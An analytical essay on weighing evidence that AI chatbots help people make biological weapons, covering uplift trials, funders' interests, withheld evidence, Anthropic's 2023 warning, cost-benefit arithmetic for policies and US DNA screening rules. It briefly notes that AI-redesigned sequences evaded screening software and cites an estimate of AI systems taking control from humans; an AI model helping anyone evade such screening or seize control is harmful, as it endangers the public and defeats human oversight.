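The likelihood ratio is now about 2.4, and a reader who hears only that some test raised an alarm should be about 51% confident in the claim rather than 77%. But readers can make this correction only if they know the other tests took place. Drug companies have to register their trials, but nobody keeps a complete public list of the biological tests that AI developers run.

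In medicine it is usually easy to guess which results are missing, because companies like to publish good news about their drugs. It is harder to guess in research on AI and biology. A developer might withhold an alarming result because it is dangerous or embarrassing, and a safety group might withhold a reassuring one because it seems dull. The published evidence could therefore make the risk look smaller or larger than it is.

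### Who ran and paid for the laboratory trial

Active Site's trial of novices found no significant benefit from chatbots. This is often called a finding against interest because people worried about biological risk ran the trial, but its funding complicates that description. Hong and colleagues received grants from Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work; the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a general charity; and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

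The result went against the researchers' expectations, since they had planned for chatbots to roughly double the success rate, and it disappointed anyone who hoped for proof of a large danger. AI developers had reasons to welcome it, because a chatbot that doesn't help novices in a laboratory is easier to sell, though any who wanted limits on open-weight competitors had reasons not to. Because the funders' interests were so mixed, the result deserves some extra weight, but less than a finding that clearly went against their interests.

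Developers and funders were involved in the trial. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on its ten-member advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations. They declare no competing interests. That may be correct by the usual financial rules, but readers should still know that employees of the companies whose chatbots were tested helped with the study.

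The advisory board had to authorise publication, so it could in theory have suppressed an unwelcome result. That would have been difficult, because the researchers had registered their plan, 153 people had taken part and 77 forecasters had predicted the outcome. The researchers also published their analysis code. These protections are a better reason to trust the main result than anyone's motives, because they would have worked even if everyone involved had wanted a different answer.

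Interests are more likely to have affected the wording, as they do in medicine. In their discussion, Hong and colleagues write that chatbots "did improve" performance at keeping cells alive, but their registered comparison for that task was not significant among all participants. The result for speed was significant, but it came from an exploratory analysis. Active Site also uses the trial to argue for repeating such studies regularly, and invites funders to get in touch. A laboratory that runs trials would probably recommend more of them whatever it found, though the recommendation is also sensible after a trial this small.

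Few people test AI models for biological risk, and their sources of money overlap. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists SecureBio among the recipients, alongside Faculty AI, which was to work on automated testing for biosecurity risks. SecureBio therefore gets money both from a funder that worries about the danger and from a fund connected to the companies whose products it tests. The two funders' interests may partly offset each other, but both would favour more testing, so neither is likely to fund an argument that the tests are a waste of money.

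### Evidence too dangerous to publish

Some authors withhold evidence because it is an information hazard, and they have a strong case. Attackers can read the same papers as defenders, and nobody can take a paper back once it is online. Even public facts can be hazardous once someone has organised them, which is presumably why the 2023 hackathon team kept its checklist private.

If such a checklist is dangerous because it organises public facts, a chatbot could be dangerous for the same reason. Anyone who thinks chatbots add nothing because the facts are already public has to explain why it would matter if the team published its checklist.

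Secrecy also hides mistakes. A SecureBio employee who took part in the discussion of the audit acknowledged that people who work on biological risk form their views partly from information they cannot share. The employee added that outsiders have no way to correct someone who has misunderstood a secret example.

1a3orn argued that an organisation that wants laws based on secret information must meet an unusually high standard. It should make its published reasoning easy to follow, state what would prove it wrong, and invite trusted critics to work with it and pay them for their time. People who must obey a law can normally examine the reasons for it, so those who ask them to give up that chance should offer something in return.

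Governments often act on secret intelligence, but their record also shows the risk of relying on it. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that nearly all the intelligence on these laboratories had come from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to notice how much depended on one man.

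A report can meet a high standard of evidence without revealing anything dangerous. An attacker gains nothing from learning how many people took part in a test, whether a control group used only the internet, who graded the answers or how the grading scale worked. The danger is usually in the questions and answers themselves. If a report also omits the harmless details, an information hazard is not a good explanation for leaving them out.

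### Ways to check hidden evidence

| Remedy | What it lets outsiders check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the methods with dangerous details removed | Whether the test could have supported the claim | Readers can't tell whether the answers were accurate |
| Giving outside reviewers access | Whether the hidden evidence matches the summary | The organisation may choose, pay or silence the reviewers |
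| Running a joint study with critics | Whether the finding survives a design that both sides accepted | It is slow, and both sides must trust each other |
| Making dated predictions | Whether the hidden evidence leads to accurate forecasts | The answer comes late, and vague wording can spoil it |

The easiest remedy is to publish the methods without the dangerous details, and there is seldom a good excuse for not doing so. But readers who see only the methods must still trust the authors about what the model said and whether it was right.

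Outside reviewers can fill that gap if they are free to disagree in public. Anthropic's 2023 work with Gryphon shows why that freedom matters. Anthropic had outsiders do the testing but summarised the findings itself and declined to discuss them further with Matsakis. The reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues goes further by having an independent body publish its own confirmation of what it has seen.

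In a joint study with critics, the two sides agree in advance on a test and on what each result would mean, which prevents the losing side from claiming afterwards that the test was flawed. Active Site's trial was a modest step in this direction. Its advisory board included Kathleen Vogel, a scholar whose work stresses how much weapons programmes depend on hands-on skill, but a full joint study would have had sceptics among its authors.

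A dated prediction is the only remedy in the table that requires no access. An organisation with good secret evidence should be able to forecast better than people without it, and anyone can later compare the forecasts with events. But governments often have to decide before the date arrives. Someone who wants a law now should therefore offer at least published methods and independent review, and add dated predictions so that lawmakers can revisit the decision.

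### Anthropic's warning of 2023

In July 2023 Anthropic published a blog post about its biological testing, and Dario Amodei told Congress about the same work. The company wrote that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get harmful information from its models. According to passages reproduced in *Propaganda or Science*, the models could give accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, often in some areas but rarely in most. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person more than the internet alone, and that this effect was probably small but growing fast.

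Amodei testified that some steps towards causing harm with biology require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and that AI could fill in some of these steps "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw "a substantial risk" that, without safeguards, AI would fill in all the missing pieces. That could greatly increase the number of people technically able to carry out a large attack.

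The 150 hours measure effort, not results, and equal less than four weeks of full-time work by one person. Participants in Active Site's trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, about 150 times as long, although they were novices and Anthropic's testers were experts.

1a3orn raised questions that readers would need answered to judge the claim. Had the experts also spent 150 hours searching the internet for the same information? Would the models still have helped someone with textbooks and a subscription to scientific journals? How small was "small", and how confident was Anthropic about the future? Anthropic also didn't explain what it had extrapolated to reach its estimate of two to three years. It could have answered most of these questions without helping an attacker.

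Anthropic's interests don't settle how far to trust the warning. Admitting that its own product could become dangerous went against the company's interest. But it also sells closed models with safeguards, and a rule requiring safeguards would be harder on developers who give their models away. 1a3orn thought the warning was some evidence, but not enough to base a law on. That was fair in 2023, when readers could see a conclusion but no data.

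The period that Amodei described ran from July 2025 to July 2026, so readers can now compare his warning with what happened.

| Claim in July 2023 | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The effect on a malicious user is probably small today | RAND and OpenAI found no significant gain in early 2024 | Consistent with the evidence |
| Models will soon help more than the internet does | Novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate on computer tasks | Mostly right for computer tasks |
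| AI may fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years | In Anthropic's trial of April 2026, every protocol written with its model still had critical errors | Not shown |
| Many more people could become technically able to attack | Chatbots did not significantly help novices complete the core laboratory tasks in 2025 | Not shown, and untested with newer models |

Active Site's trial is an unusually good check on Amodei's warning. It began almost exactly two years after his testimony and used chatbots without their usual filters, which is close to the situation he had warned about. The result is evidence against the strongest version of his warning, at least for novices in mid-2025. But the trial came at the very start of the period his warning covered, and it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

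The study of computer tasks, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, supports a weaker version. Chatbots raised novices' average score on one DNA design task from 0.167 to 0.778, and they helped on seven of the eight tests. The exception was a set of long virology problems, where novices with chatbots scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582. Of the eight tests, this one probably comes closest to filling in all the missing pieces, so the exception matters more than one test in eight normally would.

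The absence of a known attack doesn't refute Amodei. He warned about what would happen without safeguards, and Anthropic and other developers did add safeguards. He also said only that AI would make more people capable of an attack, not that one of them would carry it out, and he didn't say how large a "substantial" risk was.

For outsiders to be able to score its prediction, Anthropic needed to name a test and a number, which it could have done without revealing any dangerous answers. For example, it could have given the probability that, by July 2026, a randomised trial would find that chatbots with their safeguards switched off at least doubled the share of novices who completed a harmless stand-in for virus production.

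Anthropic correctly predicted that models would soon know much more and that this knowledge would help people with tasks done on a computer. That record is a reason to give some weight to its unpublished evidence about what models know, but not yet a reason to trust its unpublished judgements about what people could do with that knowledge in a laboratory.

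## Separating the policy recommendation from the finding

Even if Amodei's 2023 warning had fully come true, and AI without safeguards had made many more people capable of a biological attack, a government would still not know whether to restrict open-weight models, check DNA orders or stockpile vaccines. That choice also depends on how bad an attack would be, how much of the risk each measure would remove, what it would cost and whether the decision could be reversed later. Uplift experiments don't measure any of these, so a reader can accept a report's finding and still reject its recommendation.

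### Finding the break-even probability

A measure is worth adopting if:

probability × harm × share of risk removed > cost

The probability and the cost must cover the same period, usually a year. For a measure aimed only at AI, the probability should include only the marginal risk. Seger and colleagues applied a version of this rule, without numbers, when they said developers should hold back models whose risks outweighed their benefits.

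Since the probability is usually the least certain input, it helps to ask how high it would have to be for the measure to pay for itself:

break-even probability = cost / (harm × share of risk removed)

In this example, the harm comes from Righetti's central figures for a deliberate epidemic, and the other two inputs are invented.

- Harm: 2.5 million deaths × $8.75 million per life ≈ $21.9 trillion
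- Share of risk removed: 10%
- Cost of enforcement: $1 billion a year

break-even probability = $1 billion / ($21.9 trillion × 0.1) ≈ 0.046% a year

Righetti's estimates imply that a highly capable AI would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic by about 0.85 percentage points. That is far above the break-even probability, so the measure looks well worth its cost.

But suppose the measure also slows medical research, and that this costs society $20 billion a year. The total cost is now $21 billion and the break-even probability is 0.96%, so the measure no longer pays for itself. The evidence about AI is the same in both cases. An author who left out the cost of slower research could get every fact about biology right and still recommend the wrong policy.

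The size of the harm can also decide the answer. The 2001 anthrax letters infected 22 people, killed five and cost over $200 million in decontamination, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. If each death counts as $8.75 million, the total is roughly $244 million. Even if such an attack were certain every year, removing 10% of the risk would be worth only about $24 million a year. Fear and disruption would add to that, but when a report cites the anthrax letters to justify a billion-dollar measure, its case depends on the chance of something much worse.

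### A recommendation that depends on another risk

Few writers put numbers on both sides. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, is an exception. It estimates that open-weight models capable of significantly helping amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The post puts that extra chance at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths gives only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the estimate must assume a chance closer to 0.33% or a deadlier pandemic.

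At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion annually. The author doubted that the ordinary benefits of open release were worth that much, but still advised people worried about larger AI risks not to campaign against open release. The author thought open models raise public awareness of what AI can do and help outside researchers make AI safer. Both could reduce the chance of AI systems taking control from humans, which the author put at roughly 30%.

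The author also expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, mainly through such a takeover. That is about 1.6 billion deaths, so open release would offset a year's 100,000 deaths if it reduced the larger toll by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small. Someone who thinks a takeover very unlikely could accept the whole biological estimate and recommend the opposite policy. One commenter argued that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models, which would make the benefit of open release smaller. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain and did not campaign for open release.

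### When it makes sense to wait

Waiting for better evidence is safer when people can still act on it once it arrives. In an invented example, a new model would bring $30 billion in benefits a year for five years, but has a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would also cause $100 billion in expected harm a year. A one-year trial would show whether it is dangerous.

- Release the weights now: 5 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 × 100 = $50 billion
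- Wait for the trial, then release only if the model is safe: 0.8 × 4 × 30 = $96 billion
- Host the model now, and withdraw it if the trial finds danger: (30 − 0.2 × 100) + 96 = $106 billion

For an open-weight model, waiting is better than immediate release, even though immediate release has a positive expected value. For a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own servers, releasing it during the trial is better than waiting. Real trials are less conclusive, and waiting achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

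The METR post on laboratory trials accepts a few months of higher risk from a hosted model if misuse is unlikely. It also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because recent filters probably took months to develop and using them early gives developers time to reduce mistaken refusals.

### How much evidence should a law require?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued for establishing marginal risk first. They examined research on seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of open models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps they proposed:

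1. specify the threat
2. assess the existing risk
3. assess the existing defences
4. present evidence of the marginal risk
5. consider how hard it would be to defend against
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties

They also wrote that restrictions could harm competition, scientific research and outside scrutiny of AI. But they acknowledged that releasing weights is "irreversible", which makes it risky to wait until after a release for evidence.

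Bommasani and 16 co-authors applied similar reasoning to legislation in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They argued that if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites another paper on evidence-based AI policy, which Bommasani and 19 co-authors published in *Science* that year.

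*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the opposing case. It agrees that evidence is indispensable, but argues that setting the standard too high can prevent governments from obtaining it. Companies disclose what suits them, researchers study what is easy to measure, and past experience is a poor guide to unprecedented disasters. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. The paper also notes that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation.

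They add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The article later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, without saying what they were.

Supporters of the marginal-risk approach have a good answer to the tobacco comparison. Casper and colleagues chose disputes in which the warnings turned out to be right, and by 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer. The warning about Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories was also urgent, but it was false. Any principle for acting on weak evidence has to work for false warnings as well as true ones.

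Their critics can reply that a lack of proven marginal risk may only reflect a lack of good studies. Active Site's trial would probably have missed a doubling of novices' success, and no trial of that size could show whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is above or below 0.046%. Comparing each new model with the last can also hide a gradual increase. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 10%, none adds much, but together they multiply it by about 2.6 (1.1¹⁰). In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* still recommended judging open models by their marginal risk, but noted that most evaluations don't systematically compare them with existing tools and models.

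The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues wanted strong evidence for highly committal policies, while Casper and colleagues mainly wanted governments to help uncover and study the risks, and proposed 15 regulatory goals for doing so. A law that makes developers disclose their safety tests imposes little burden and produces evidence, so weak evidence can justify it. A ban on releasing model weights imposes a much larger burden and would stop some of the outside research that could show whether the ban was necessary, so it needs stronger evidence.

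### Which measures depend on the AI claim

| Measure | What must be true about AI | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting open-weight release | Open models add to what attackers can get from closed models and other sources | Less competition, research and outside scrutiny |
| Adding safeguards to hosted models | The models help attackers, who can't easily switch to an unprotected one | Refusals of legitimate questions |
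| Making developers liable for harm | A court can establish that a model contributed to an attack | Legal uncertainty and overcautious models |
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | Very little, as long as attackers need to order DNA | Checks, delays and lost sales |

The case for restricting open weights depends most heavily on the claim that AI adds risk. Suppose a restriction removes 30% of the risk that AI adds, while screening removes 30% of the total risk. Righetti's model gives 2,000 expected deaths a year without a highly capable AI and 14,000 with one. If AI adds nothing, the restriction saves nobody and screening saves 600 lives a year. If AI adds as much as Righetti imagined, the restriction saves 3,600 and screening saves 4,200. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that AI adds this much, and an 80% chance that it adds nothing, would expect the restriction to save 720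 lives a year and screening to save 1,320. Real measures won't remove equal shares, but screening keeps some of its value even if the warnings about AI are wrong.

It takes less evidence to justify safeguards on hosted models than restrictions on open weights, because developers can adjust the safeguards within days if a model refuses too much or too little. The safeguards are less useful if an open-weight model offers the same help, since an attacker can use that instead.

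Liability doesn't require the state to predict the risk, because a developer pays only after harm occurs. It works better for small, frequent harms than for a pandemic. It is hard to prove how an epidemic began, let alone that it wouldn't have happened without a chatbot. No company could pay damages of $21.9 trillion either, and a developer that expects to go bankrupt in any disaster has little reason to prevent the worst ones.

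### The open letter of June 2026

In June 2026, AI executives, scientists and security specialists signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA and RNA. NSCEB (2026), the US commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind (Quartz, 2026). Sayash Kapoor, who had argued for assessing marginal risk first, also signed (Berkman Klein, *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2026).

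His signature is consistent with his earlier position. The full text, in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), describes the evidence on what AI means for present-day threats as "genuinely mixed" and states that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". The history supports this, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first steps towards screening to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, long before chatbots could discuss virology. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) did present screening as a way to reduce misuse of "AI-enabled biotechnologies", but a sceptic about AI could reject that argument and still support the policy.

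The signatories' interests also deserve some attention. Screening puts most of the work on DNA suppliers, so AI companies can support it at little cost. Suppliers that already screen would benefit from a law that makes their competitors do the same. Jason Gammack, an executive at one such supplier, writes in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away revenue, while companies that skip it may win the order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, among the challenges for screening policy.

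### The new American rules on synthetic DNA

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy that replaces the 2024 framework. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules could lose their federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

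The older system relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. Under the new one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards and check that screening systems meet them, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. This should give the government better evidence about how much of the risk screening removes.

For now, that share is uncertain. The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NTI, which campaigns against nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to them. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of *Science*'s reporting, the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall pointed out that there are other ways to alter DNA. She considered screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. In the same account, Esvelt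 welcomed the policy but expected it to create a great deal of work for biosafety officers, and Endy doubted whether NIST would get enough money. The officers' time and NIST's funding belong in the calculation even though neither appears on a DNA supplier's bill.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set targets that could help fill in the missing numbers. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72% of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). The risk could fall by less than 72% if attackers find another supplier or method, or by more if the fear of being traced deters them. They also want legitimate customers to keep getting DNA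 cheaply and easily, which limits how much screening can cost.

Screening may also become less effective over time. In 2025, researchers reported that some AI-redesigned sequences could evade screening software in computer tests. Companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared, but future weaknesses will need fixes too, so the cost of screening includes maintenance.

### Signs that the recommendation came first

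The first sign is that a report omits the cost of the policy it recommends. The open letter describes screening as one of the "least disruptive" biosecurity measures but gives no figure for its cost or for the share of risk it would remove. That omission is understandable in a short letter, but a long policy report that describes the danger at length and never mentions the cost of its remedy has made only part of the case for it.

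Another warning sign is that no result would change the recommendation. Sentinel Bio set targets for screening that could clearly be missed, so anyone can check in 2030 whether the plan worked. The post on open-weight models also lists developments that would make open release look harmful, such as models that speed up AI research by half or significantly accelerate research on new biological weapons. Without such conditions, readers can't tell when a report's advice has stopped applying.

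Some authors recommend the same policy whatever the finding. An alarmed author might call for restrictions because uplift is large, because it is small but growing, or because nobody knows how large it is. An opponent of regulation might argue that rules are unnecessary if uplift is small, premature if it is unknown, and too late if it is large, because attackers already have the models.

To check whether a recommendation depends on a report's main finding, a reader can reverse the finding and see whether the recommendation changes. The recommendation to screen orders would stand even if AI added nothing to the risk, but its supporters can point to a separate reason that is more than 20 years old. Other evidence could still undermine the recommendation, for example if NIST's tests showed that approved suppliers missed most dangerous orders.

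## Three reports assessed from start to finish

The checks fit on one sheet of paper, with one row for each. In each row, the reader writes a short answer, the report page it came from and a verdict.

| Check | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Claim | The main claim in one sentence, including the model, user, task, comparison, date and probability |
| Citations | How many independent sources of data support it |
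| Comparison | How people did without the model |
| Measure | What the authors counted or scored, and which rung of the ladder of claims that reaches |
| Risk estimate | The probability of an attack with and without AI, and the assumptions behind it |
| Source | Who wrote it, who paid, and which answer would have suited them |
| Withheld evidence | What is missing, and whether it would help an attacker |
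| Recommendation | What it would cost, how much risk it would remove, and which finding would change it |

The source is assessed after the evidence because someone who looks up the funder first may look for faults in the experiments or excuse them. The verdicts are also better kept separate than added up into a score, since a full list of funders can't make up for a missing control group.

### A warning from RAND

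RAND published the final version of *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* on December 31, 2025. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments are too reassuring because they assume that making a biological weapon takes tacit knowledge that a chatbot can't provide. They want assessors to drop that assumption.

In June 2025, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) reported that three models could accurately guide users through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. RAND's summary of the final version, published in December, reports the same result but adds that models can already guide motivated users "to develop biological weapons". This is a stronger claim, because developing a weapon takes more than recovering a virus in a laboratory. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites the paper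 as a serious challenge to the idea that tacit knowledge protects us, but notes that neither it nor similar work demonstrates the whole path to a weapon. The ending of Brent and McKelvey's abstract, however, became milder. The June version warned that it might already be too late for better benchmarks to help, while the December summary says only that broader measures may still be necessary.

Much of the argument depends on what "tacit knowledge" means. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, Brent and McKelvey use the term for knowledge that people can't easily put into words, so anything a person writes down stops being tacit. Other writers use the term differently. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test of "tacit knowledge" with questions whose answers are obscure to anyone outside the field.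 Every model tested beat 63%, a score that only about one in five PhD experts would exceed, and none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. The essay *Tacit Knowledge* uses the term for physical procedures that depend on feel, judgement and years of practice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that AI can provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, and cites a written virology test. The statement is true if "tacit knowledge" has OpenAI's meaning. It can't be true in Brent and McKelvey's sense, because a chatbot communicates only in words. In the essay's sense, a written test can't show whether it is true.

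Their definition also limits what their tests could find. Brent and McKelvey held conversations with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged the guidance accurate. The tests could have had a different result, since the models could have given useless instructions. But a conversation can't reveal that a step takes hands-on practice if the model doesn't mention it. To find that out, someone has to put beginners in a laboratory, as Los Alamos did in its small pilot. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), the account of that pilot, uses "real uplift" only for help that shows up in physical work, and notes that there have been few public attempts to measure it.

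RAND's summary doesn't mention any novices or a comparison group working without a model. The conversations therefore belong on the first rung of the ladder of claims, with the chatbot transcripts of April 2026. They are somewhat better evidence than those transcripts because Brent and McKelvey named the models and worked through a whole task instead of collecting alarming answers.

Their main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who bombed Oslo in 2011. He had no scientific training, learned online how to make explosives, and solved one unexpected problem after another. Brent and McKelvey think his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques people use with animal viruses.

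The case is good evidence that a determined amateur can master difficult technical work without a teacher, but it has three weaknesses as evidence about AI and biology. First, Breivik made explosives, whereas cell cultures are alive and can fail for reasons that a beginner can't see. Second, he is a single case, picked because he succeeded, and Aum Shinrikyo failed at biological weapons with far more money and people. Third, he had no chatbot, which is the hardest weakness to square with the paper's title. If the internet was enough for him, AI has less to add for people like him, although it might increase the number of such people.

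*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* takes the opposite side, arguing that assessments pay too little attention to tacit knowledge and to the difficulty of making all the stages of a weapons programme work together. Active Site's trial suggests that each side is right about some tasks. Most novices with only the internet learned to measure small volumes of liquid, the essay's opening example of a tacit skill, but few produced the harmless virus.

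The paper appeared in "Expert Insights", RAND's series for perspectives on policy. RAND publishes its experiments in a different series, which includes the 2024 study that found no benefit from chatbots. McKelvey wrote more cautiously in that series. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a research report he co-wrote, concludes that a language model can provide relevant instructions for common laboratory procedures, and calls for a more rigorous study of its own grading tool. Readers should also be careful about counting Brent twice. Righetti thanks Brent and the sceptic Ben Ouagrham-Gormley among the people he consulted for his risk estimate, so Brent's views may already have influenced it.

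RAND can reasonably withhold the full conversations, but its summary also leaves out harmless details, such as the number of conversations, how Brent and McKelvey scored them and how often the models were wrong.

Brent and McKelvey recommend benchmarks that test whether a model can guide someone through each element of a technical project. Such benchmarks would be worth building even if the paper were wrong about tacit knowledge, because they could show where models fail. The case for broader interventions, such as limiting who may use the most powerful models, depends much more on the claim in the paper's title. The abstract and summary don't quantify the increase in risk, so a reader can't weigh it against the drawbacks of those interventions.

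This paper gives readers reason to believe that three models from 2024 could accurately describe how to recover a known virus, and that nobody should treat the need for hands-on skill as a guaranteed barrier. It does not show that a novice could follow the description, or that AI has made an attack more likely.

### A sceptical review

Aidan Peppin and 12 co-authors posted *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* as a preprint in December 2024 and published it at a conference in June 2025. Page numbers here refer to the conference version. They asked whether public evidence supports two claims about how AI might increase the danger: that language models could help people find information and plan an attack, and that biological design tools could help them make biological agents more harmful than any found in nature.

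Peppin and colleagues state their conclusion differently on different pages. On page 764, they write that popular concerns are "not supported by the available scientific evidence". On page 766, they write that the evidence suggests that language models do not meaningfully increase the risk that someone could plan and carry out an attack. The first claim could be true because nobody had studied the risk properly, but the second needs studies that looked for a meaningful increase and found none. They are most careful on the closing page, where they call dismissal of the risk "irresponsible" and describe harm from AI as a future risk.

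Peppin and colleagues explain that they chose these two routes to harm because policy makers discussed them most (p. 765). They don't explain how they searched for studies or decided which to include, so readers can't tell whether they missed any. Their table on page 766 lists four studies of language models. Soice and colleagues had no group without chatbots. RAND and OpenAI found no significant gain. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3, but the table lists the statistical significance of that result as unclear. Yet Peppin and colleagues write in the caption that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, which is true of the RAND and OpenAI studies but unknown for Anthropic's.

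The evidence in the table is weaker than it looks for two more reasons. The table gives RAND's sample size as 45 people, but RAND's main comparison was between 12 teams. The same company, Gryphon Scientific, also took part in all three studies that had a comparison, as Peppin and colleagues themselves point out (p. 765). If Gryphon's tasks or scoring failed to detect a benefit from using a chatbot in one study, they may have failed to detect it in the others.

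Two negative results prove little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that RAND's and OpenAI's studies each had a 30% chance of detecting modest help from language models if it existed, and a 95% chance of finding nothing if it didn't.

likelihood ratio for modest help = (0.7 × 0.7) / (0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.54

A reader who thought modest help was 50% likely should now think it about 35% likely. Accounting for the overlap between the studies would make that drop even smaller.

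Peppin and colleagues also argue that better information may not matter much, because an attacker still needs materials, skills and a laboratory. They recommend studying the whole "biorisk chain", meaning every step from intending an attack to releasing a pathogen. The recommendation is sound, but the argument confuses how likely an attack is with how much AI raises that likelihood. An attack may "remain low" in likelihood, as they put it on page 765, even if AI multiplies that likelihood by four. Their ratings of the difficulty also vary. They call the barriers "formidable" on page 765, but rate the barrier to making a known virus as medium in a table on page 768.

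One of their figures shows how the same number can serve either side. They write that, by some estimates, only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and materials (p. 765). One source for it is Esvelt's 2022 testimony to the US Senate, whose title warns of agents "as lethal as nuclear devices". To him, 30,000 people was probably an alarming number. The preprint's other source is Righetti, whose 2025 report implies a much larger group. Multiplying his central values for people with enough money by the share who could make an influenza virus without AI gives:

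- biology PhDs: 150,000 × 20% = 30,000
- other science graduates: 20 million × 1% = 200,000
- everyone else: 200 million × 0.1% = 200,000

That makes 430,000 people, about 14 times as many. The two figures may cover different groups, since Righetti's includes people who could succeed if they tried, many of whom have never worked in a laboratory. A reader who sees the 30,000 figure again should check whom it includes.

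At least one citation is wrong. On page 767, Peppin and colleagues write that the risks from design tools are mainly limited to states and sophisticated users, and cite three works. One is a paper about a multilingual chatbot by Cohere, the AI company where Peppin works. The error looks like a mix-up in the reference list, and the other two works may still support the sentence.

The paper's handling of newer evidence matters more. Its abstract stayed the same between December 2024 and June 2025, although new evidence appeared in that time. On page 767 the paper quotes OpenAI's statement that its "deep research" system can help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. This is evidence about information and planning, the first route the paper set out to examine, but it appears in a separate section on "other potential threat models" and is therefore left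 out of the assessment of language models. The paper also mentions the Virology Capabilities Test as a possible way to study laboratory help, but doesn't report how well o3 had done on it.

Later studies have supported part of the review and made the rest out of date. The result of Active Site's trial fits the review's view that laboratory work is a separate obstacle. But the fourfold gain that novices made on computer tasks contradicts its view that language models add little to the internet. Chatbots failed to help on only one set of tasks, and Scale AI notes that everyone had received a key reference paper for those, which probably left less for a chatbot to add. Peppin and colleagues were therefore right that a chatbot is of little use to someone who already has the right document, but most people don't have it. Their low opinion of design tools is also out of date, because researchers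 have now used Evo to design working viruses that infect bacteria.

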